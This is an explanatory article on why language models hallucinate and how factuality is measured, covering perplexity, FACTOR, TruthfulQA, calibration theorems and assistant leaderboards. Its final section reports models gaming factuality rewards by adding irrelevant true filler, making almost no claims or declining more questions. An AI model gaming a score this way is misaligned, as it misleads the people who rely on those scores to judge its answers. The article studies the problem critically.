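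| Questions | Answers that were right | AUC of log-loss | AUC of semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 64.2% | 66.4% | 88.4% |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 48.3% | 65.6% | 73.7% |
| MedicalQA | 22.0% | 69.0% | 68.8% |

An AUC of 66% has limited practical use. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow normal curves of equal width, a threshold that catches 80% of the wrong TriviaQA answers would also flag about 60% of the right ones. A semantic entropy threshold that catches the same share of wrong answers would flag about 20% of the right ones.

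Semantic entropy lost its advantage on the medical questions, where the model was usually wrong. The AUCs have standard errors of about 3 to 6 points, so the two methods may not be exactly equal there. Still, sampling can't expose an error the model makes every time, such as a private model's repeated claim that AlphaEvolve is a game. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) notes that recent surveys found limited progress in detection accuracy despite many new methods.

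One wrong name hardly changes the average perplexity of a long answer, so *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) includes a baseline that scores each token separately. This can locate an improbable name or date. But a token can also be improbable because it is an unusual word for something true, and the baseline will miss a false name to which the model assigns high probability.

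## Would a perfect predictor of text tell the truth?

A perfect predictor of human text would state falsehoods as often as people write them in the same context. On a subject where most writers are wrong, the model with the lowest possible perplexity would usually be wrong too. Real models learn from limited data, so they may also make up an answer when a fact is missing from it.

### The lowest possible perplexity

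Let *p* be the distribution of human text and *q* the distribution a model predicts. The model's average log-loss is

$$L(q)=H(p)+D(p\,\|\,q)$$

Here *H* is the entropy, the uncertainty that remains even for someone who knows *p* exactly. *D* is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's predictions are from *p* and is zero only when they match. Lowering the log-loss therefore moves a model towards what people write, whether or not it is true.

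Take the question of what happens to people who crack their knuckles a lot. The right answer is that nothing in particular happens, but many people believe that it causes arthritis. Suppose that 70% of the answers on web forums mention arthritis and 30% are right. Three models that consider only these two answers would score as follows:

| Model | Probability of "arthritis" | Probability of "nothing" | Log-loss | Perplexity |
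|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect predictor | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.61 | 1.84 |
| Undecided | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 2.00 |
| Mostly truthful | 0.05 | 0.95 | 2.11 | 8.27 |

The mostly truthful model has more than four times the perplexity of the perfect predictor. The perfect predictor is wrong 70% of the time if it draws its answers at random from these probabilities, and every time if it always gives its most likely answer.

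But the right prediction depends on the context. If 95% of medical reference works say that cracking knuckles is harmless, a perfect predictor gives that answer a probability of 0.95 when it continues a medical reference work. FACTOR takes its items from sources that the experimenter trusts, so it tests models on text where the accurate prediction is mostly also the true one. A perfect predictor could do very well on Wiki-FACTOR and still repeat the myth that cracking knuckles causes arthritis when it continues a forum thread.

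### Training on contradictory text

Real models aren't perfect predictors, and they might favor the truth when their training data contradicts itself. Krestnikov (2026) tested this with mathematics problems in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*. Each problem appeared in the training text twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that matched these frequencies would give each solution half the probability.

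When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters assigned 59% of the probability to the correct solution. When every error followed one consistent false rule, the correct solution got 49%, and most of the shortfall from 50% came from the wrong solutions being slightly shorter. Models with up to 3 billion parameters, trained on a larger set of problems, gave similar results. With consistent errors, the model usually preferred the more common kind of solution. It preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% of pairs when 80% did.

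So a real model can be a little more truthful than a perfect predictor of the same text, at least when people make many unrelated errors. A popular myth is more like the consistent rule, since thousands of people repeat the same falsehood. Krestnikov found one exception, a consistent rule that corrupted only the first multiplication in a problem, where the correct solution got about 56%. The experiments don't show why that rule was different.

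The experiments also show that comparing a true statement with individual false ones, as FACTOR does, can overstate accuracy. With random errors, the 86-million-parameter model assigned a higher probability to the correct solution in 87% of pairs but gave it only 59% of the total probability, because the rest was split among many wrong solutions.

### TruthfulQA and imitative falsehoods

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) introduced the term "imitative falsehood" for a false answer that has high likelihood on a model's training distribution. Imitative falsehoods should become more common as prediction improves. GPT-3 made a different kind of error when it gave 14812 as the product of 1241 and 123, because a better predictor would multiply correctly.

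TruthfulQA has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. The researchers wrote questions that some people would answer wrongly, tried them on the largest GPT-3 model, and discarded those it consistently got right. That left 437 questions, and they then wrote 380 more without testing them. Models answer in their own words, and "no comment" counts as truthful, though the researchers scored informativeness separately. The best model was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human participant.

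Within each family, the largest models were generally the least truthful. The last column of this table is calculated from the published scores:

| Model | Truthful | Informative | Both | Truthful share of informative answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 350 million parameters | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% | 20% |
| GPT-3, 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% | 22% |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% | 20% |
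| GPT-3, 175 billion | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% | 19% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 43.6% | 54.3% | 10.3% | 19% |
| GPT-Neo-2.7B | 40.0% | 78.9% | 21.9% | 28% |
| GPT-J-6B | 26.8% | 90.0% | 18.2% | 20% |

Much of the decline came from larger models giving fewer empty answers. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model wrote only "You smash a mirror", while the largest wrote that you will have seven years of bad luck. The larger models asserted more falsehoods, but the truthful share of informative answers stayed near 20% at every size of GPT-3.

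GPT-Neo-2.7B and GPT-J-6B were also tested in the FACTOR study. GPT-J-6B had lower perplexity and higher Wiki-FACTOR accuracy, but it repeated more misconceptions and was less truthful on these questions, even counting only informative answers.

Lin and colleagues selected questions in a way that made the test especially hard for the largest GPT-3 model. This can't fully explain why larger models were less truthful, because the GPT-Neo family showed the same trend. They also changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, and on those questions larger models were more truthful. This supports imitation as the explanation, though the original questions may also exploit other weaknesses.

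The largest GPT-3 model was truthful on 12.5% of questions with a prompt that encouraged falsehoods, 20.4% with the standard prompt and 58.1% with one that encouraged truthfulness, although its perplexity on a fixed text is the same in all three cases. Much of the gain over the standard prompt came from uninformative answers, since the share of answers that were both truthful and informative rose only from 18.2% to 21.4%.

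### Later models and the multiple-choice version

In an appendix, Lin and colleagues report that this decline with size reversed in the largest models from three newer families, including InstructGPT and DeepMind's Gopher. These models' scores on the multiple-choice version rose with size, though very slowly. Some of the models had training or instructions that encouraged honesty, and one from Anthropic still got worse with size when the researchers left out those instructions.

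The LLaMA base models also improved with size. On the single-answer score, where a model must give the one true answer a higher likelihood than several false ones, Sakai and colleagues report 25.3% for LLaMA-7B, 28.3% for 13B, 30.4% for 33B and 30.8% for 65B. Each score has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the total rise of 5.5 points is unlikely to be chance. Better prediction no longer went with worse answers to these questions, but it helped much less than it did with encyclopedic facts, as the same models gained 14 points on Wiki-FACTOR.

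The options in TruthfulQA's multiple-choice version can give away the answer. For example, if two options mean the same thing, neither can be the only right answer. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could in theory score 79.6% without seeing the questions. This flaw matters most when a model sees all the options together. It shouldn't have inflated the LLaMA scores, because that method calculates the likelihood of each answer without showing the model the others. Lin and colleagues responded to the flaw with a new multiple-choice version.

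### Facts that appear only once

A model could generate falsehoods even if nobody ever wrote anything false. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved a lower limit on how often this happens with "arbitrary" facts, which a model can't work out from other facts, such as what someone had for lunch last Tuesday.

The argument starts from a method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If 20% of the factual statements in a training set contain a fact mentioned nowhere else in it, then about 20% of new statements from the same source will contain facts that the training set lacks. A calibrated model must assign about that much probability to statements outside its training set. Nothing in the training data separates the true ones from the false ones, which are far more numerous, so nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods.

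The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The training set consists of *n* documents drawn independently from one unchanging source. Each contains at most one arbitrary fact, and none contains a falsehood.
- For every true statement there are at least e^*s* plausible false ones.
- After training, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and have the same expected frequency.

With probability at least 1 − η, the share of the model's output that is false then satisfies

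$$\text{hallucination rate}\ \ge\ \mathrm{MF}-\mathrm{Mis}-\frac{3e^{-s}}{\eta}-\sqrt{\frac{6\ln(6/\eta)}{n}}$$

MF is the "monofact" rate, the number of facts that appear exactly once divided by *n*. Mis is the model's miscalibration, on a scale from 0 to 1. It measures how far the model's probabilities for statements differ from the statements' average frequency in real text, after grouping statements that the model generates with similar probability. This measures calibration on whole facts rather than single words. Kalai and Vempala point out that old models that predicted each word from only the previous two were well calibrated on single words but mostly produced gibberish.

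Suppose there are 100 million documents, a monofact rate of 20%, a million false statements for every true one, and an η of 1%. The last two terms are then 0.0003 and 0.0006, so a perfectly calibrated model must hallucinate at least 19.9% of the time. For birthdays, with only 364 wrong dates for each right one, the third term alone is 0.82 and the limit becomes useless.

The theorem doesn't explain arithmetic errors or invented references, because arithmetic follows rules and real publications usually appear in many places. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited model capacity may explain the invented references. That would fit Smith and colleagues' finding that larger models gave more accurate references.

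### Generating and judging statements

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the argument to errors of all kinds by relating generation to a yes-or-no task, deciding whether a statement is valid. Half of the test statements come from the training distribution, which they assume to be free of errors. The other half are drawn at random from the set of plausible errors, *E*. The model's own probabilities serve as the judge, and a statement passes if its probability is above 1/|*E*|. If *V* is the set of valid statements, then for any base model

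$$\text{generation error rate}\ \ge\ 2\times\text{misjudgment rate}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

The last term, δ, also measures miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model generates statements that pass and how often such statements occur in the training distribution.

Suppose each true statement has 364 false alternatives. The model has learned facts that account for 80% of the statements people make, and it spreads the remaining 20% of its probability evenly over all other statements. On the test, it wrongly rejects the true statements it hasn't learned, which are 20% of the valid half, or 10% of the whole, and it makes no mistakes on the false half. The learned facts make up 80% of both its output and real text, so δ is zero. The lower limit on its error rate is 2 × 10% − 1/364, or 19.7%, and its actual error rate is about 19.9%.

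Training on log-loss tends to keep δ small. If a model generated the statements that pass too often or too rarely, multiplying all their probabilities by one factor and rescaling would lower the loss, so training should find that improvement. But perplexity is not very sensitive to δ. In the same example, the model could move probability from the unlearned statements to the facts it has learned:

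| Probability on learned facts | False output | Added log-loss per statement | Rise in perplexity at 20 tokens per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.14 nats | 0.7% |
| 99% | 1% | 0.43 nats | 2.2% |
| 100% | 0% | Infinite | Infinite |

A model with 0.7% higher perplexity could therefore hallucinate a quarter as often. Perplexity becomes infinite only at the last step, when the model assigns zero probability to everything it hasn't learned, because people will sometimes state one of those facts.

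For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues also prove a version that includes questions and the reply "I don't know". They assume that each question has one right answer, chosen at random and independently of the others, and one way to write it. With *N* training examples, at least 99% of the time

$$\text{error rate}\ \ge\ \mathrm{sr}-\frac{2}{\min_c|E_c|}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta$$

Here sr is the singleton rate, the share of examples that are the only one to answer their question, and |*E<sub>c</sub>*| is the number of wrong answers to question *c*. This version does work for birthdays. With a singleton rate of 20%, 100 million examples and δ at zero, the minimum error rate is 18.0%. They also prove that a calibrated model can get its error rate down to about 20.1% in this case, so the minimum can't be raised much.

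Better prediction does remove other errors. A model that looks only two words back must continue "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" in the same way. If the only options are "her mind" and "his mind", it will be wrong at least half the time. A model that looks further back can get both right and will also have lower perplexity.

### Tests of the theory

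Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, varied the monofact rate directly. They trained simple models that predict each word from only the previous one on 10,000 statements about films. As the monofact rate rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0 to 50%. The models also became less calibrated, so a hallucination rate below the monofact rate is compatible with the theorem. They used the theorem's formula as a guide and didn't check its exact limit.

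They then deliberately made models miscalibrated. They fine-tuned Google's T5-Small on invented biographies with a monofact rate of about 28%, and late in training they repeated 5% of the examples ten times. Hallucination fell by roughly 40%, while accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same. Without the repetition, that accuracy kept improving slowly and hallucination stayed higher.

The effect depended on the model and on when examples were repeated. In two GPT-2 models, repeating examples late increased hallucination, while repeating them early reduced it by 8 to 10%. Miscalibration therefore helps only if it moves probability towards facts the model has learned. These experiments support the link between rare facts and hallucination, but they used short, artificial statements. Nobody has tested the limits on the full training data of a large model.

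Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, proved that giving up calibration isn't enough to eliminate hallucination in Kalai and Vempala's setting. If a model ever generates a statement outside its training data, it almost certainly hallucinates some of the time. With 364 false statements for each true one, there is at least a 95% chance that 94% or more of the model's new statements are false. This assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Real models can often work out a new statement from others, or reword one they have seen, and the result has little bearing on those cases.

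The experiment used simple models trained on 2,350 customer reviews. The more often a model produced new text, the more often people and other language models judged that its output wasn't a plausible review. This tested whether the text made sense, which has little to do with factual accuracy.

### Predicting an answer without asserting it

Kalai and Vempala warn that their theorem doesn't make hallucination inevitable, and Kalai and colleagues say it is inevitable only for base models. A program with a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers could avoid hallucinating by replying "I don't know" to everything else, but it would predict text very poorly. A base model produces "I don't know" about as often as the phrase appears in its training text, and people seldom write about facts they don't know, such as a stranger's birthday.

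However, a system built on a good predictor doesn't have to state its best guess. If the model gives each of 365 dates nearly the same probability, software can detect this and reply "I don't know". This changes only how predictions are turned into answers, so the model's perplexity stays the same. The theorems set a minimum hallucination rate for systems that generate text according to calibrated probabilities, so they don't apply to a system that abstains in this way. Post-training can also teach an assistant to decline to answer.

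Declining to answer when confidence is low works for unknown birthdays but not for popular myths. The perfect predictor in the knuckle example gives "arthritis" a probability of 70%, so a rule that requires 50% confidence would still allow the false answer. To avoid that answer, the system needs either a context in which accurate writers would be likely to answer or training that rewards true answers over common ones.

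## Can perplexity or FACTOR show how factual a current assistant is?

Neither perplexity nor FACTOR can reliably show how factual a current assistant is, and outsiders usually can't calculate either one for the leading commercial assistants. Post-training changes a model's probabilities for reasons that have little to do with facts, so an assistant can have worse perplexity than its base model and still give better answers. FACTOR is less sensitive to changes in confidence, but it tests facts in the middle of an encyclopedia article, and current models often fail to recall the same facts in other settings. Researchers therefore mostly ask assistants questions and check the replies, although those tests also have weaknesses.

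### Perplexity after post-training

Post-training does not reward a model for predicting what people write, so the model's perplexity on human text can get worse. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared assistants built from Llama 2 and OLMo with their base models on nine collections of text, including Wikipedia, recent BBC stories and conversations with chatbots. The assistants had higher perplexity on all nine. Their perplexity was still higher after the researchers trained both kinds of model further on text from the same sources.

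The assistants did have lower perplexity on text they had written themselves. On that text, they gave the most likely next token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with less than 0.7 for the base models. So when an assistant's answer has low perplexity under its own model, that is partly because the assistant wrote it.

A model with higher perplexity on web text can still give better answers. *Better Question-Answering Models on a Budget* (2023) describes small OPT models given extra training on instructions, including OPT-2.7B from the FACTOR study. The training raised that model's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 11.8 to 12.1, but its answers became better than those of the untuned OPT-6.7B, which had a perplexity of 10.3. All the models still hallucinated heavily, so the training probably improved how they responded to questions more than what they knew.

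*EvoLM* (2025) reports correlations close to zero between perplexity on held-out text and accuracy across post-trained versions of small models. Huang, Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.95 between bits per character and TriviaQA scores across base models. The two results aren't directly comparable, because *EvoLM* tested reasoning and used models that were more alike.

### Confident errors

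Training on log-loss encourages calibration. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form of post-training, instead uses pairs of replies and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. That objective does not tie the probabilities to how often a reply is correct. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered questions directly. A model trained with DPO was badly calibrated, while one trained only on example replies stayed closer to its base model.

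Accuracy can rise while calibration gets worse. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites OpenAI's report on GPT-4 as evidence of this. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, found that both got worse when they put 22,267 trivia questions to five base models and the assistants built from them. They measured confidence by the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities, which is one divided by its perplexity. A confident answer is one that scores at least 0.95, so its perplexity is at most about 1.05. The last column of this table follows from the published counts:

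| Model | Accuracy, base → assistant | Confident errors, base → assistant | Share of confident answers that were wrong, base → assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 52.3% → 41.6% | 97 → 1,366 | 3.9% → 24.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.9% → 37.9% | 50 → 1,768 | 2.6% → 25.6% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 55.3% → 45.6% | 38 → 596 | 2.6% → 10.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 57.7% → 47.6% | 56 → 560 | 3.2% → 10.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 51.0% → 43.4% | 104 → 2,061 | 3.7% → 23.5% |

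Very low perplexity was therefore a good sign that a base model's answer was correct, but a much weaker sign for an assistant's. Sampling more answers wouldn't expose most of these errors. When the researchers sampled ten more answers to each question that an assistant had confidently got wrong, it repeated the same false answer all ten times in 68.4% of cases.

The fall in accuracy is harder to interpret. Software marked an answer correct if it contained an accepted name, so a reply that declined to answer would count as wrong. Accuracy could therefore have fallen even if the assistants had lost no factual knowledge.

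Huang, Li and colleagues attribute most of the added overconfidence to changes in the models' weights, but their own counts suggest that the chat format matters at least as much. In a separate test, they gave the assistants the same plain prompts as the base models:

| Model | Confident errors, base | Assistant, chat format | Assistant, plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
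| LLaMA-3-8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

Removing the chat format eliminated about half of the increase for Mistral-7B, two thirds for Qwen3-8B and 85% for LLaMA-3-8B. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) points out that most earlier work tested such models only in the chat format, so that work couldn't have detected this.

### Running FACTOR on an assistant

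A change in confidence can worsen perplexity without changing which completion a model prefers, so it affects FACTOR less. But post-training also changes which completions a model prefers. Li and colleagues compared how highly Llama 2 and its chat version ranked the actual next word, ignoring the probabilities, and the chat version did worse. A lower FACTOR score after post-training could therefore mean that the assistant had become worse at predicting encyclopedia prose rather than lost facts.

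Researchers can run FACTOR on an open assistant, as Wu, Shen and colleagues did with Llama-2-7B-chat. They can't measure FACTOR or corpus perplexity on most commercial assistants, because both require the probabilities a model gives to text it didn't write. Commercial services typically return only the model's reply, sometimes with probabilities for its tokens. Many assistants also write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and a probability calculated without that reasoning is a poor guide to the answer a user would get.

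### Facts that a model has stored but can't recall

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested only what models write, so it did not need their probabilities. It tested 13 models in two ways on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia.

To test whether a model had stored a fact, which they call encoding, they gave it the article up to the point where the answer appears. The model then had to finish the sentence or answer a question about the fact. It passed if more than half of its gradable replies were right on at least one task. They didn't let models reason first, since a model might then work out a fact it hadn't stored.

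To test recall, the researchers removed the article and asked four questions, with two wordings in each direction. For example, they might ask where Oasis played their first gig and, in reverse, which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The model had to pass all four. They ran the test with and without "thinking", in which the model reasons before answering.

Frontier models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had encoded 95 to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26 to 34% directly, and 11 to 12% even with thinking.

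The definitions exaggerate this difference, because a model needs to pass only one of two tasks to show encoding but all four to show recall. A model with an independent 92% chance of passing each task would encode 99% of the facts but recall only 72%, even though every task was equally hard. In practice, a model's results on different tasks for the same fact are not independent, so the exaggeration is smaller.

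Comparisons are more convincing when they use one definition throughout. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most viewed fifth of articles and 94.5% of those from the least viewed fifth. It directly recalled 84.6% of the encoded facts from the popular articles and 63.3% of those from the obscure ones. Thinking added 11.3 points for facts from the popular articles and 20.1 for those from the obscure ones.

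A FACTOR item resembles the encoding test because a passage from the source article comes right before the fact. It is easier in one respect, since the model only has to prefer the true completion to three false ones. A model could therefore do well on Wiki-FACTOR and still fail when a user asks about the same fact without the article.

Recognizing an answer can also be easier than producing it. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts on Calderon and colleagues' direct questions and 74% on their reverse questions. When models could choose the answer from a list, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones. The pruned models could similarly pick out answers they no longer wrote, though for a different reason.

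Perplexity probably tracks how many facts a model has stored more closely than how well it recalls them. As Gemma 3 models grew from 1 to 27 billion parameters, the share of facts they had failed to store fell from 85% to 23%, while recall failures became a larger share of the remaining errors.

### The FACTS Leaderboard

Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, combine four tests of assistants, and the overall score is the average of the four:

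- **Parametric:** 2,104 short questions that the model answers from memory.
- **Search:** 1,884 questions that the model answers with a web search tool, the same one for every model.
- **Grounding:** long answers that must rely only on a document in the prompt.
- **Multimodal:** about 1,500 questions about images, where an answer must include the essential facts and contradict none.

These are some of the scores from December 2025:

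| Model | Overall | Parametric | Search | Grounding | Multimodal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 76.4% | 83.8% | 69.0% | 46.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.1% | 63.2% | 63.9% | 74.2% | 46.9% |
| GPT-5 | 61.8% | 55.8% | 77.7% | 69.6% | 44.1% |
| o3 | 52.0% | 57.1% | 74.8% | 36.2% | 39.9% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 51.3% | 30.6% | 73.2% | 62.1% | 39.2% |

The rankings differ so much that no single perplexity per model could reproduce them all. Claude 4.5 Opus answered less than a third of the questions from memory but did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro with a search tool. In March 2026, Doroshenko, who writes a newsletter on AI benchmarks, reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led the online leaderboard with an average of 67.7%, scoring 78.9% on Parametric and 85.6% on Search, and that GPT-5.2 led on Grounding with 76.2%.

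Google built the tests, and its own Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the Parametric answers and grades the replies. People checked every drafted answer, and the ranking stayed the same when o3 and Grok 4 shared the grading, so any bias towards Google's models is probably small. The automatic judge for image questions is less dependable, since human raters agreed with only 63% of the contradictions it reported.

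### Counting refusals separately

A test that reports only accuracy rewards guessing. On the Parametric questions, o3 was slightly more accurate than GPT-5 (57.0% against 55.7%), but it also gave more wrong answers (about 41% against 31%), because it declined to answer only 1.9% of the questions while GPT-5 declined 13.3%.

Several short-answer tests therefore grade each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) is a 1,000-question version of OpenAI's SimpleQA with duplicates removed, wrong answers corrected and topics balanced. Google DeepMind (2025) reports 54.5% accuracy on this version for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

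The most recent scores come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, released in October 2026, which covers subjects such as law, health and software engineering. Its net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, so declining to answer costs nothing. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%. The published figures imply roughly these results:

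| Model | Net score | Correct | Incorrect | Declined or partly correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54 | 59% | 5% | 37% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46 | 68% | 22% | 10% |

Fable 5.1 would be the better choice for someone who can check the answers, and Gemini 4 Carbon for someone who can't.

The test's "hallucination rate" is the share of incorrect answers among all replies that weren't correct. Fable 5.1's rate is about 69%, although only 22% of all its replies were wrong. A model that knows very little can get a very low rate by declining to answer nearly every question. On an earlier version of the test, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, according to Artificial Analysis, while GPT-6 Astra had the highest net score.

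Companies also publish hallucination rates from internal tests, which outsiders can't check. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) found that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a rate of 4.2%, then 2%, then 4.2% again, all within about a day. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimates. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that the model's technical documentation omitted the number of test items. The margin of error on 4.2% would be nearly two percentage points either way with 500 items and about half a point with 5,000.

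### Long answers and how models game the scores

Tests of longer answers mostly check each claim separately, as FActScore does. *FactBench* (Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also labels a claim undecidable when web searches don't settle it. It tested models on 1,000 prompts of a kind that often leads to errors. The 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 did no better than the 70-billion version, even though the larger one gave more accurate scholarly references in Smith and colleagues' tests.

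Such scores become less informative once developers train models to raise them. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce five training methods that had been reported to improve factuality, and could not fully reproduce any of them. They then applied all five to the same model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and compared the results on biographies, other long answers and two sets of short questions. The only significant improvements were a small one on biographies and one that resulted from extremely short answers.

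The reward in one method, FactGRPO, shows how a model can raise its score without answering better. If *T* is the number of claims in an answer and *S* the number that evidence supports, its main term is

$$\frac{S}{1+T}$$

An answer with six supported claims out of ten scores 6/11, or 0.55. Adding five true but irrelevant statements raises this to 11/16, or 0.69. The full reward includes a relevance term, but it had little influence, and 36% of the model's biographies contained such filler.

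Other methods raised their scores by having the model make fewer claims or answer fewer questions. On biographies, FAITH had the highest share of supported claims, 37.4% against 35.1% for the original model, but its biographies averaged only 0.6 claims, compared with 27.6 for the original. On SimpleQA, FLAME raised accuracy on attempted questions from 18.1% to 21.5% by having the model decline more often, but accuracy over all questions fell slightly, from 3.4% to 3.2%.

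The choice of evidence affected the scores more than any training method did. Checking biographies against the person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results lowered the share of supported claims by about 20 points and changed the ranking. Two of the researchers also labeled 300 claims by hand. On the claims where they agreed, the software was right about 97% of those it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected, so it was counting many true claims as unsupported.

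Amatya and colleagues conclude that "higher automatic scores need not imply more truthful answers". Their evidence that the methods don't work is weaker, because they trained each method only once, on one fairly small model, and their attempt to reproduce FactGRPO's original results used only a tenth of its published training. But filler, very short answers and extra refusals can raise these scores in a model of any size, so a reported gain means little unless the number of claims per answer and the share of questions the model declined are also reported.
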